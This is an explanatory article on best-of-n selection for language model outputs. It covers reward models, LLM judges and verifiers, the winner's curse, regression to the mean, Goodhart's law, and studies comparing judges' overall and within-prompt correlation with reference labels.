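# Best-of-n selection by a quality score, and whether the chosen outputs hold up under a different evaluator

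## What best-of-n selection does and what the winner's score reports

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from a language model without changing the model. The model generates several outputs for the same prompt, a scorer grades each one, and only the output with the highest score is kept. This works because language models sample their answers, so repeating a prompt usually produces different outputs, and some may be better than others. People also call the procedure reranking or rejection sampling, though "rejection sampling" now mostly refers to a way of building training data.

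The outputs sampled for one prompt form the *candidate pool*, and n is its size. The *selector* is the scorer used to choose among them. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes three steps: draw n responses independently from the model, compute a score r(x, y) for each response y to the prompt x, and return the highest-scoring response. Computation grows with n because the model has to generate every candidate, while each additional candidate adds less benefit than the one before.

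Suppose someone asks for a three-sentence summary of a news article and the model writes four different summaries. The selector grades each one out of 100. Later, a second reader who wasn't involved in the choice grades the same four on the same scale. The marks below are invented.

| Summary | Selector | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 80 |
| B | 91 | 84 |
| C | 84 | 86 |
| D | 71 | 70 |
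| Average | 81 | 80 |

The selector gives B the top score, 91, and discards the other three. The second reader gives B only 84 and would have kept C. B is still a decent pick, because the second reader scores it 4 points above the average summary, but the selector's scores put it 10 points above.

A *second evaluator* is a judge, metric, person or test that reads the chosen output and played no part in choosing it. The *retained share* is the winner's lead over a random candidate under the second evaluator, divided by its lead under the selector. In this table, it is 4/10, or 0.4. If a study treats the second evaluator's scores as the truth, they become its *reference label*, and the study can also measure *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement that the selector captured. A perfect choice (C) would have gained 6 points over a random pick and B gained 4, so the recovery is two-thirds.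 *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) calls the two policies that recovery compares "judge-greedy" selection, which takes the top judge score, and "oracle-optimal" selection, which takes the top reference label.

The *within-prompt correlation* measures how far two evaluators agree about candidates for the same prompt. It is the correlation between their scores after subtracting each evaluator's average for that prompt. For these four summaries it is high, about 0.87, yet the selector still missed the best one. Four summaries of one article are too few to generalize from, so studies pool many prompts before reporting this correlation.

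### Kinds of selector

A *reward model* is a model trained, usually on human preferences, to give an output a numerical score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the usual construction. Engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a layer that produces a single number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a person's verdict on which is better, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the verdicts through the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula:

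P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and if a scores 1 point higher than b, a wins about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding 100 to every answer's score would not change any prediction. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero. It ranks answers to a prompt, and a winner's score of 2.3 means little without something to compare it with.

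An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed to score or compare outputs, typically without special training for the task. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement for open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question comes with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge reads the question, the response and one criterion, writes a short critique, and answers True or False. The response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. In a variant, the judge rates the response from 0 to 10 on each criterion instead. Both scales have a maximum, and the *ceiling effect* occurs when many good candidates score so close to it that the scores no longer show differences in quality.

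Code and mathematics allow a third approach, a verifier that runs tests or compares the final answer with a known one. The verifier often returns only pass or fail. If no tests exist beforehand, a model can write them, though their quality then limits how good the selection can be. In a software repair system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, a model writes ten candidate edits, each with its own testing script. The system keeps the three edits that pass the most model-written tests, and a further model-driven step picks one of the three.

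Selectors also differ in whether they give each output its own score (*pointwise scoring*) or choose the better of two outputs (*pairwise scoring*). *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise scoring with collecting preferences and pointwise scoring with work that needs calibrated absolute judgments, such as grading students. Reward models learn from pairs but then score one output at a time.

Pairwise selection runs like a tournament, and comparing every pair takes 6 comparisons for four candidates and 120 for sixteen. Some methods keep the number of comparisons to a fixed multiple of n, but Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, found even these impractical in small trials. They note that pointwise scoring is also demanding, because an off-the-shelf judge tends to need several criteria and an average over several calls. They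 used listwise selection instead, in which the selector sees all the candidates at once and returns the number of the best one. Pairwise and listwise selection pick a winner without grading it on an absolute scale, so inflated grades are mostly a problem for pointwise scoring. However, a win rate is inflated in the same way if it is calculated from the comparisons that picked the winner.

### Origin and present use

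*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is the earliest work that recent papers cite for best-of-n selection. The OpenAI group collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and trained reward models on them. They mainly studied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs score higher, and used best-of-n as a simpler way to test which score was better to optimize. They selected summaries by reward model or by ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary, and then had people judge the selected summaries. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a clearly lower level of human approval, than selection by reward model. Human readers thus served as second evaluators. The group also encountered what is now called *overoptimization*, selecting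 so hard on a score that true quality falls while the score rises.

Many later writers follow the account OpenAI gave in a 2022 post. Qualities people want in an answer, such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, are hard to measure, so developers optimize a proxy that is easier to measure. Best-of-n is perhaps the simplest way to do this. The post's example was WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web. Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers beat the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. Even choosing from 4 answers significantly increased how often people preferred the result.

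Best-of-n selection is now routine at run time. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, spending extra computation on a single query. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, reports that many evaluation and deployment pipelines use a judge to choose among several candidate runs.

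Published benchmark results show the gain. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model solved 77.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, averaged over ten trials without extra computation. According to R&D World, the company also reached 82% by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding any that broke the visible regression tests, and letting an internal scoring model choose among the rest. The two figures are comparable because both measure the share of issues solved, not the average mark that the scoring model gave to its own picks.

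For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, a candidate may be a whole attempt. Running n attempts requires n copies of the working environment, which is difficult when that environment is someone's laptop. Bhandari and colleagues therefore applied selection at each turn. One model proposes four or eight next actions, a second, more capable model picks one, and only that action runs. They report accuracy gains of 5–10% on long terminal tasks. Two candidates per turn did hardly better than one.

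A second use is filtering training data. The developer generates candidates for many prompts, keeps the best and trains the model further on those alone. Lambert reports that successful settings use 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt. In his example, five prompts have four scored completions each. Keeping the top completion for each prompt yields scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best scores overall takes two completions from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best score was 0.6. The second method depends on a 0.7 on one prompt meaning the same as a 0.7 on another, which is doubtful when the reward model was trained only on differences between answers to the same prompt.

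People do the same selection by hand when they generate several outputs and show only the best one in a paper, demonstration or advertisement. The viewer may never learn how many others there were.

### One number for choosing and for reporting

Summary B wins in the table above with a score of 91, which is then logged as its quality. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so B would still win if every summary scored 20 points lower. But the logged score is meant to measure how good B is, and selection has inflated it. B won partly because it is good and partly because the selector overrated it, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. This is the *winner's curse*: an option chosen for its high estimate tends to be worse than that estimate.

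Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, describe how the highest observed score can rise as the pool of candidates grows, even when all candidates have the same expected score, because the judge's scores vary from call to call. The same bias can affect comparisons between whole AI systems. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) set up pairs of systems with identical true quality, gave one system more variants to choose from, and reported the score of each system's best variant on the same data used to select it. The system with more variants came out ahead 71–88% of the time, whereas an unbiased comparison would have split the wins evenly.

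The remedy is to score the winner again, using a score that had no influence on the choice. How much this helps depends on how independent the new score is of the first. A judge's score can be treated as the sum of the output's quality, preferences that many language models share, preferences particular to one family of models (those from one developer's line, which tend to have much of their training in common), the quirks of the individual judge, and random variation between calls. A new score can correct only for the parts that it draws independently of the first.

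Scoring the winner again with the same judge corrects only for luck in the score that selected it. Shah and Li prove that one extra score, independent of the scores used for selection, is enough for an unbiased estimate of what this judge would give the winner on average. They also warn that the judge's average can disagree with human preferences. A judge that favors long answers will still favor them on the second call. The method also needs a judge whose scores vary between calls. A reward model normally returns the same score for the same text, so running it again adds no information.

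An evaluator that is a larger or newer model from the selector's family has some biases of its own but probably shares the family's. It is easy to choose one without noticing. Zhang and colleagues trained models on scores from either GPT-OSS-20B or the unrelated Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They graded all the results with GPT-OSS-120B, which they reserved for evaluation but which belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B.

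A judge's scores may also depend on whether it is related to the model that wrote the candidates. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, the judge GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. *K-Bench* could not distinguish favouritism from a real difference in judgement, and it treats Luna's pooled ranking as its least trustworthy number.

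**A judge from another model family** removes more of the shared preferences, and is often the best an automatic pipeline can do for essays or advice. It still leaves any errors that language models have in common. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had judges from several families score the same 1,920 candidate programs, and used unit tests (small programs that check whether code does what it should) to determine which were correct. It found that the inflation was not limited to one family.

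Human judgments, tests and exact answers go wrong for different reasons than language models do, so studies usually use them as reference labels. They are still fallible. In the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that automatic checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality, so a program can pass every test and still be unreadable. A check also has to be one that wasn't used to select the output. The visible regression tests in Anthropic's procedure helped choose the winning patch, so they are part of the selector, and passing them again would add no evidence.

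## Why the winner's score falls on a second reading

A simple statistical model gives the expected fall in a winner's score when the same judge scores the output again, when another judge scores it, or when a perfect reference label replaces the judge's score. Some fall is normal in all three cases, even when the choice was good.

### The four parts of a score

The calculation starts by subtracting the prompt's average, meaning the average score the selector would give over everything the model might write for that prompt. What remains is the candidate's lead over a typical output (negative if it is worse than typical). This lead is the sum of four parts:

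lead = quality + shared error + private error + noise

The three error terms cover the preferences and random variation described earlier. *Shared error* is the lasting preferences that the selector shares with a second judge, *private error* is the lasting preferences that the second judge lacks, and *noise* is the random variation between calls.

Whether an error is shared or private therefore depends on the second judge. For example, a preference found in only one family of models is a shared error if both judges come from that family, but a private error if the second judge comes from another.

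When the same judge scores the winner again, only the noise changes. For a reward model that always gives a text the same score, the noise is zero. A different judge has its own private error and noise, which had no influence on the choice. They are as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it, so over many prompts they average out, leaving quality and shared error. A perfect reference label would leave only quality.

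In the model, the four parts are independent. This is a simplification because the style a judge prefers could well be more common among good answers, or among bad ones.

### How high the top score rises by luck

If all the candidates are equally good, the highest score goes to the one the selector overrated most, and its entire lead over the others comes from scoring error.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why the projects that organizations pick tend to disappoint them. Its example, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), has three options that are each truly worth zero. An analyst's estimate of each option is right on average but varies with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst always picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate averages 0.85, though the option is still worth zero. The average rises to 1.03 with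 four options and 1.54 with ten.

These figures are the *expected maximum* of n standard normals, or m(n), the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.51 for 100. It grows slowly because a new draw raises the maximum only if it is larger than all the earlier ones, and the sixteenth draw has a 1 in 16 chance of that.

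The older name, winner's curse, comes from auctions. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the one that wins is often the one that overestimated it most. The optimizer's curse occurs even when one person chooses alone among several uncertain estimates.

The winner's overestimate doesn't depend on the errors following a bell curve. Ben-Haim gives a short proof comparing the option with the highest estimate to the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, because it won, and its true value is no higher, because the other option is the best. So the winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's. If the estimates are right on average, the best option's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

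Real differences in quality reduce the problem, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with estimates that vary by 1. When Δ is 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. The paper originally gave this figure as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after learning of an error in their simulation. When Δ is 2, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, and the winning estimate is still too high by 0.21 on average. The winner's score can therefore be inflated even when the selector nearly always chooses correctly.

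Specialists in such decisions still miss this. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decisions published over a decade in *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler. All but two evaluated a decision policy using a model estimated from data, which tends to overstate the policy's benefit because of the winner's curse.

### A formula for any second reading

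Candidates for one prompt usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. We can calculate how much of that lead to expect on a second reading if the two sets of scores are *jointly normal*. This means that each set follows a bell curve and that the average second score changes linearly with the first score.

Call the selector's score S and the second evaluator's score Y, both measured from their averages for the prompt. The winner's S is on average m(n) times the standard deviation of S. The straight line passes through zero, and its slope is the covariance of Y and S divided by the variance of S. (The covariance measures how far two scores move together. Here it equals the combined variance of the parts that both readings contain.) Multiplying the winner's average S by the slope gives

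expected gain under Y = m(n) × Cov(Y, S) / SD(S)

The gain is relative to a random candidate, whose expected lead is zero.

Animal breeders use the same calculation, known as the breeder's equation, R = h²S. S is how far the selected parents exceed the herd average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h², the heritability, is the fraction of the parents' advantage that passes on. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this equation for systems that measure several proposed changes and adopt the one that measures best. In best-of-n selection, h² corresponds to the share of the score's variance that comes from real quality.

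### A worked example

Suppose there are 16 candidates and the variances are 1 for quality, 0.5 for shared error, 0.5 for private error and 1 for noise. The selector's scores then have a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73. The winner's expected lead is 1.73 × 1.77, or about 3.06 points.

Each part contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance, and the table shows how much of each contribution appears on a second reading.

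| Part of the score | Variance | Selector's score | Same judge again | Different judge | Perfect reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Shared error | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Private error | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 1 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Winner's lead** | **3** | **3.06** | **2.04** | **1.53** | **1.02** |

The winner's true gain is a third of what the selector's score suggests. Scoring the winner again with the same judge lowers its lead by a third, and scoring it with a different judge lowers it by half, to 1.53. That is still 50% higher than the true gain, because the two judges have an error in common.

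Comparing these two judges cannot reveal how large their shared error is. If the variance of quality were 0.5 and that of shared error 1, the first three totals would stay at 3.06, 2.04 and 1.53, while the true gain would be only 0.51. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure without the shared error, such as a test or a human reader. Shared error is a real danger, given the inflation that *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found across model families.

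Averaging several readings before choosing also has limited value. Averaging eight readings of each candidate would cut the noise variance from 1 to 0.125 and raise the true gain from 1.02 to 1.21. More readings could raise the gain to at most 1.25, because averaging would not remove private and shared error.

Published results seem to disagree about whether repeated readings make a judge more accurate. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) asked judges to find the first mistake in mathematical solutions, then took a majority vote over eight runs of the same judge. Voting raised accuracy from 54.5 to 60.9 for a small DeepSeek model and from 50.9 to 71.5 for QwQ-32B-Preview, measured by an F1 score out of 100 that penalizes both missed mistakes and false alarms. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges grade 2,377 student essays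 at least three times each, and concluded that averaging makes a judge's score more stable but not more accurate.

The difference is probably due to how noisy the judges were. Sunkavalli's essay judges were already fairly consistent after one or two readings, so averaging had little noise left to remove. QwQ-32B-Preview evidently varied a lot from run to run. A larger DeepSeek model, which was already more accurate, gained only 2.3 points from voting.

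### A fall does not mean that selection failed

In the worked example, the winner loses half its lead when a different judge scores it. The selector was still useful, because the winner's true quality is 1.02 points higher than a random pick's. A perfect selector would have gained 1.77 points, so this one recovered 58% of the possible gain.

Comparing the second evaluator's scores for the winner and for a random candidate from the same pool shows whether selection improved the output by that evaluator's standard. If the difference is close to zero across many prompts, it did not. If the winner scores higher, it did, although errors shared by both evaluators may account for part of the difference.

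The fall is *regression to the mean*, which occurs whenever someone selects extreme results from a noisy measurement and measures them again. Students with the best marks on one exam tend to do a little worse on the next, because some of them had a lucky day. Low scores likewise tend to rise, and neither shift requires a change in the judge's standards. In the example, the lowest-scoring of the 16 candidates starts 3.06 points below average, and the same judge would put it only 2.04 below on a second reading.

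These are averages, and a single winner's score can rise or fall. With the variances above, roughly one winner in five would score higher when the same judge read it again. Rereading one winner therefore gives only weak evidence about whether the selector's scores are sound.

Under the formula, the share of the lead retained on a second reading is Cov(Y, S) / Var(S), which doesn't depend on the number of candidates, n. For the different judge, it is 0.5 with either 4 or 16 candidates. But the leads on both readings grow with n, and so does the gap between them. With 4 candidates, the selector's lead is 1.78 and the true gain is 0.59, an overstatement of 1.19 points. With 16, the overstatement is 2.04 points even though the output is better, so a developer who tracked only the size of the fall would think that selection was getting worse.

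A retained share can also be low because the second evaluator uses a narrow range of scores. If its scores are spread half as widely as the selector's, the winner's lead will be half as large, even if both rank the candidates in the same order. Dividing the lead under each evaluator by that evaluator's within-prompt standard deviation removes this effect. In the jointly normal model, the ratio of the two leads then equals the within-prompt correlation, which can be much lower than a judge's agreement with people over a whole dataset. When the second evaluator is a perfect reference label, this correlation also equals the recovery, which is why both are 0.58 in the example.

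### Goodhart's law and the limits of the model

Goodhart's law states the problem more broadly. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four ways this can happen. The calculation above matches *regressional* Goodhart, where the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so picking a high value of the measure selects for both the goal and the noise. They call it the simplest of the four and write that "it cannot be avoided", because any inexact measure will have some noise to select.

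It is also the mildest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, applies it to reward models with a formula that divides the winner's lead between true reward and noise according to their variances. In the worked example, the true reward's share is 3.06 × 1/(1 + 2), or 1.02 again. If this were the only problem, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality, so stopping early would save computation but never give a better output.

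In their experiments, the true reward did not keep rising with the score, so regressional Goodhart alone cannot explain the result. They suggest that the noise may not follow the assumptions, or that another kind of Goodhart effect may be present. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that hard selection can be harmful when extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve allows.

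Selecting by score can lower true quality even when quality and the score's error are normally distributed, if the error depends on quality. Selection raises true quality only when quality and score have a positive covariance. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that, when quality and error are jointly normal, optimizing the score also improves quality if quality varies more than the error. The error is then too small to make the covariance negative, even if it is perfectly negatively correlated with quality.

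The worked example doesn't meet that condition. Its errors have a combined variance of 2, while quality has a variance of 1, and selection helps only because the errors are independent of quality. If their correlation with quality were −0.8, the covariance between quality and score would be about −0.13, and the highest-scoring output would be slightly worse than a random one. This could happen with a judge that gives confident answers higher scores, on questions where the better answers express uncertainty.

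A related bias arises even with a single candidate, when a system accepts an output only if it seems to be an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a change that makes things worse by some amount e, measured with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of e. The change passes only when the error overstates it by more than e, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the average overstatement is 1.53e, so the change appears to help by about half of e when it actually does harm of e.

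### Harsh and lenient judges

Judges also differ in *severity*, a general tendency to give low or high marks. Unlike the errors discussed so far, severity affects every candidate for a prompt equally, so it doesn't change which one is chosen.

Smith and Winkler use a small example to show why an error common to all the options causes no winner's curse. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision-maker will choose an overestimated option. If the errors always match, they don't affect which option is chosen. Both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen estimate is right on average.

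Judges can nevertheless differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli's judges graded 977 practice essays, written in Portuguese for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest judge's average mark was 219 points below the most lenient judge's, yet all 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

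A correlation between two evaluators' scores ignores differences in their average marks, so it can't show whether one marks more harshly than the other. That makes it a poor guide to whether a student will pass an exam with a fixed pass mark. It doesn't matter when choosing among candidates for one prompt, because lowering every candidate's score by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged.

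Comparing the winner's raw scores from two judges can mislead, because one judge may be harsher overall. In the earlier example, summary B fell from 91 points to 84. If the second reader had scored every summary 20 points lower, B would have received 64, and its apparent fall would have grown from 7 points to 27. Its lead over the average summary would still have been 4 points, so comparing leads avoids this problem.

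Rereading only the winner can also mislead if the judge model has been updated since the first reading. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer model versions and found that scoring severity differed in every pair, by as much as 133 points. A developer who reread old winners with an updated judge might see all their scores fall because the new version is stricter. Rereading a random candidate from each pool at the same time would reveal this, because those scores would fall too.

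The wording of the instructions can have a similar effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, two judges rejected too many programs under a strict instruction and accepted far too many under a lenient one, though the programs and the unit tests stayed the same.

A judge's severity does matter if the developer pools scores from different judges or keeps every output above a fixed mark. A very lenient judge can also cause a ceiling effect, where many candidates get the top score and can't be ranked. What looks like severity may also apply only to some candidates. If a judge is harsh only on long answers, it makes an error that other judges don't share, and this will change which candidate wins. Sunkavalli recalibrated the judges on essays that people had already graded, which removed each judge's overall severity or leniency but not its disagreements about particular essays.

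### Comparing the formula with measured data

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (preprint, August 2026) measured how much selection inflates a score when choosing among prompts, not outputs. The procedure tries up to 100 candidate prompts on a set of test questions, keeps the most accurate one, and compares that accuracy with its accuracy on fresh questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were used to classify the sentiment of sentences, sort subjective sentences from objective ones, and label news stories by topic.

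Because the correct labels are known, scoring doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The only error comes from which questions happen to be in the test set, so this checks the noise part of the model but not shared or private error.

The bias grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, as the formula predicts. It reached 8.8 percentage points of accuracy with 100 prompts and 100 questions on the task of spotting subjective sentences.

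The size of the measured bias is plausible as well. An accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. If 100 prompts were equally good and their luck were independent, the winner's accuracy would be too high by up to 2.51 × 0.05, or about 0.125. The measured bias is lower, and real prompts differ from this idealized case in two ways that would lower it. Some prompts are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. All the prompts also face the same questions, and an easy set raises all their scores, much as a lenient judge would. If the prompts' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.05 and their luck were independent, the formula would give a bias of 0.089. It would give the same bias if the prompts were equally good but their luck had a correlation of 0.5. Both effects probably contribute.

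Another finding in the preprint supports this. When the winner's score was corrected by subtracting the bias that independent prompts would produce, the correction overshot so far that leaving the score alone was better.

Overlap between candidates should make the bias smaller, but the preprint presents it as a reason why the bias exceeds the textbook case. The preprint estimates that its pools of 105 to 111 prompts behave like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. With 3.5 independent draws and a standard deviation of 0.05, the bias would be no more than about 0.05, well below the measured 0.088. The bias was measured directly, so it deserves more trust than the estimated count, but the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

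The overlap may also matter less for best-of-n selection among outputs. The 16 answers a model writes independently to the same prompt may be alike, but that similarity already appears in the formula as a small spread of scores within the prompt. The expected maximum is still that of 16 draws, and both the true gain and the overstatement shrink with the spread.

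## Good overall agreement and poor choice among candidates for one prompt

In the jointly normal model, a selector's recovery equals its within-prompt correlation with the reference label. Developers who check an LLM judge usually score outputs for many prompts and instead report one correlation with the reference labels across the whole dataset. That overall correlation can be high simply because the judge and the labels agree about which prompts the model handles well. Such agreement doesn't help best-of-n selection, where every candidate answers the same prompt.

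### Prompt averages and deviations

Suppose a model writes three answers to an easy prompt and three to a hard one. The table gives invented marks out of 100 and each mark's *deviation*, the mark minus that evaluator's average for the prompt.

| Prompt | Answer | Judge | Reference label | Judge's deviation | Label's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 92 | 90 | +2 | 0 |
| Easy | B | 89 | 93 | −1 | +3 |
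| Easy | C | 89 | 87 | −1 | −3 |
| Hard | D | 64 | 50 | +4 | 0 |
| Hard | E | 58 | 44 | −2 | −6 |
| Hard | F | 58 | 56 | −2 | +6 |

The overall correlation between the judge's marks and the labels is 0.97, because both are high for the easy prompt and low for the hard one. But the judge's top-scored outputs, A and D, are only average for their prompts. A random pick would do equally well on average, so the judge's recovery is zero. Choosing B and F instead would have gained 3 and 6 points. The within-prompt correlation, which uses only deviations from each prompt's mean, is also zero.

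The overall correlation combines both kinds of agreement:

overall r = r_between × √(b_S × b_Y) + r_within × √(w_S × w_Y)

Here r_between is the correlation between the two evaluators' prompt averages, and r_within is the within-prompt correlation. The judge's variance splits into a share b_S from differences between prompts and a share w_S from differences between answers to the same prompt. The labels' variance splits the same way into b_Y and w_Y. If prompts differ a lot and answers to the same prompt differ little, r_within hardly affects the overall correlation. Treating a high overall correlation as evidence of agreement within each prompt resembles what social scientists call the ecological fallacy, in which someone takes a pattern among groups as evidence about the individuals inside them.

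### A judge tested on 5,000 prompts

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Eddie Landesberg, March 2026) measured both correlations on the same data. The 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, where people question anonymous models and vote on the answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers from Meta's Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B wrote three, two with the same instructions and one with different ones, and the larger Llama-405B wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. Each answer also had a stored quality score between 0 and 1, which Landesberg used as the reference label.

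GPT-5's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 within prompts (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.30). Choosing the top-scoring answer recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. *Top-1 accuracy*, the share of prompts on which the judge picks the answer with the best label, was 31.6%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Under the formula, these shares mean that only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47 comes from agreement about answers to the same prompt. With the same agreement on prompt averages, a judge with no ability to rank those answers would still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41, and a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 1 would have reached only 0.63.

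A judge like this can still be useful for comparing whole systems, because its errors on individual answers tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this use on a very similar set of Arena prompts. They adjusted a cheap judge's scores to match more expensive labels, available for 5% of the data, and then ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. But errors that favour one system do not cancel out, and the adjusted scores overrated a deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

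Adjusting the scores does little for selection if their order stays the same. When Landesberg made an order-preserving adjustment to the scores of five other judges, the overall correlation rose by 23% on average while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. He then let the adjustment also depend on answer length, which can change the order. Recovery rose by 2.6 points, mostly because length broke ties, but the judges' pairwise preferences became less accurate.

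Correlation and recovery also depend on the mix of candidates. The dataset included a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had written badly on purpose. Adding it to the pool raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling the four serious answers apart. The gains came from recognizing an answer that almost any reader would reject, so a recovery figure applies only to pools like the one it was measured on.

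### Ties and pairwise comparison

GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, whereas their labels matched in only 16.1%. On 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random. When neither the judge nor the labels had a tie, they agreed on the better answer 67.6% of the time. Counting unresolved ties as coin flips reduces this to 55.2%, barely better than chance.

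On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg tried to break the ties by averaging five scores for each answer. Ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but the accuracy of the choices rose by only 3 percentage points.

Another option is to send only the doubtful prompts to a better evaluator. The gap between the top two scores was nearly always zero here, so it couldn't serve as a measure of doubt to identify the prompts that most needed rechecking. Landesberg also had the judge output a range with a stated 95% chance of containing the right score. The width of that range had a correlation of 0.26 with the benefit of correcting the choice. Checking the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges captured 26% of the improvement that an ideal choice of the same number of prompts would have brought.

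Asking for a direct comparison made a much bigger difference. For 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 compared the two answers side by side and either picked one as better or declared a tie. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among 3,662 pairs that had tied on score despite having different labels, GPT-5 picked the better answer 78.5% of the time in direct comparison. The judge could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not show. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included the deliberately bad answer.

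Landesberg cautions that choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. This is true of top-1 accuracy, since a random guess between two answers is right half the time. But recovery doesn't depend on the number of candidates in the jointly normal model, and recovery from separate scores was almost identical in the two tests, at 21.1% and 21.0%. So if pairwise judging fails with four candidates, the larger pool alone doesn't explain it.

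The evidence for four candidates is mixed. Landesberg first reused the existing comparisons and credited each candidate for its wins, which raised recovery on 3,741 prompts from 20.7% to 51.3%. But he had all six possible comparisons for only 0.02% of the prompts.

A stricter test used all six comparisons on every prompt. A simulated version used only four, to match the compute needed to score each answer separately. The table shows the recovery.

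| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

With both judges, the full set of comparisons did worse than separate scores and required processing more than twice as much text. These samples are too small to establish that pairwise judging is worse. Four comparisons beat six for both judges, though six provide more information, so chance probably had a large effect. Still, the gain from 21.1% to 61.2% may not carry over to larger pools. Developers who want to use comparisons should test them on pools of the size they plan to use.

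### Other judges and repeated samples from one model

On a shared sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg tested five other judges that scored each answer separately.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
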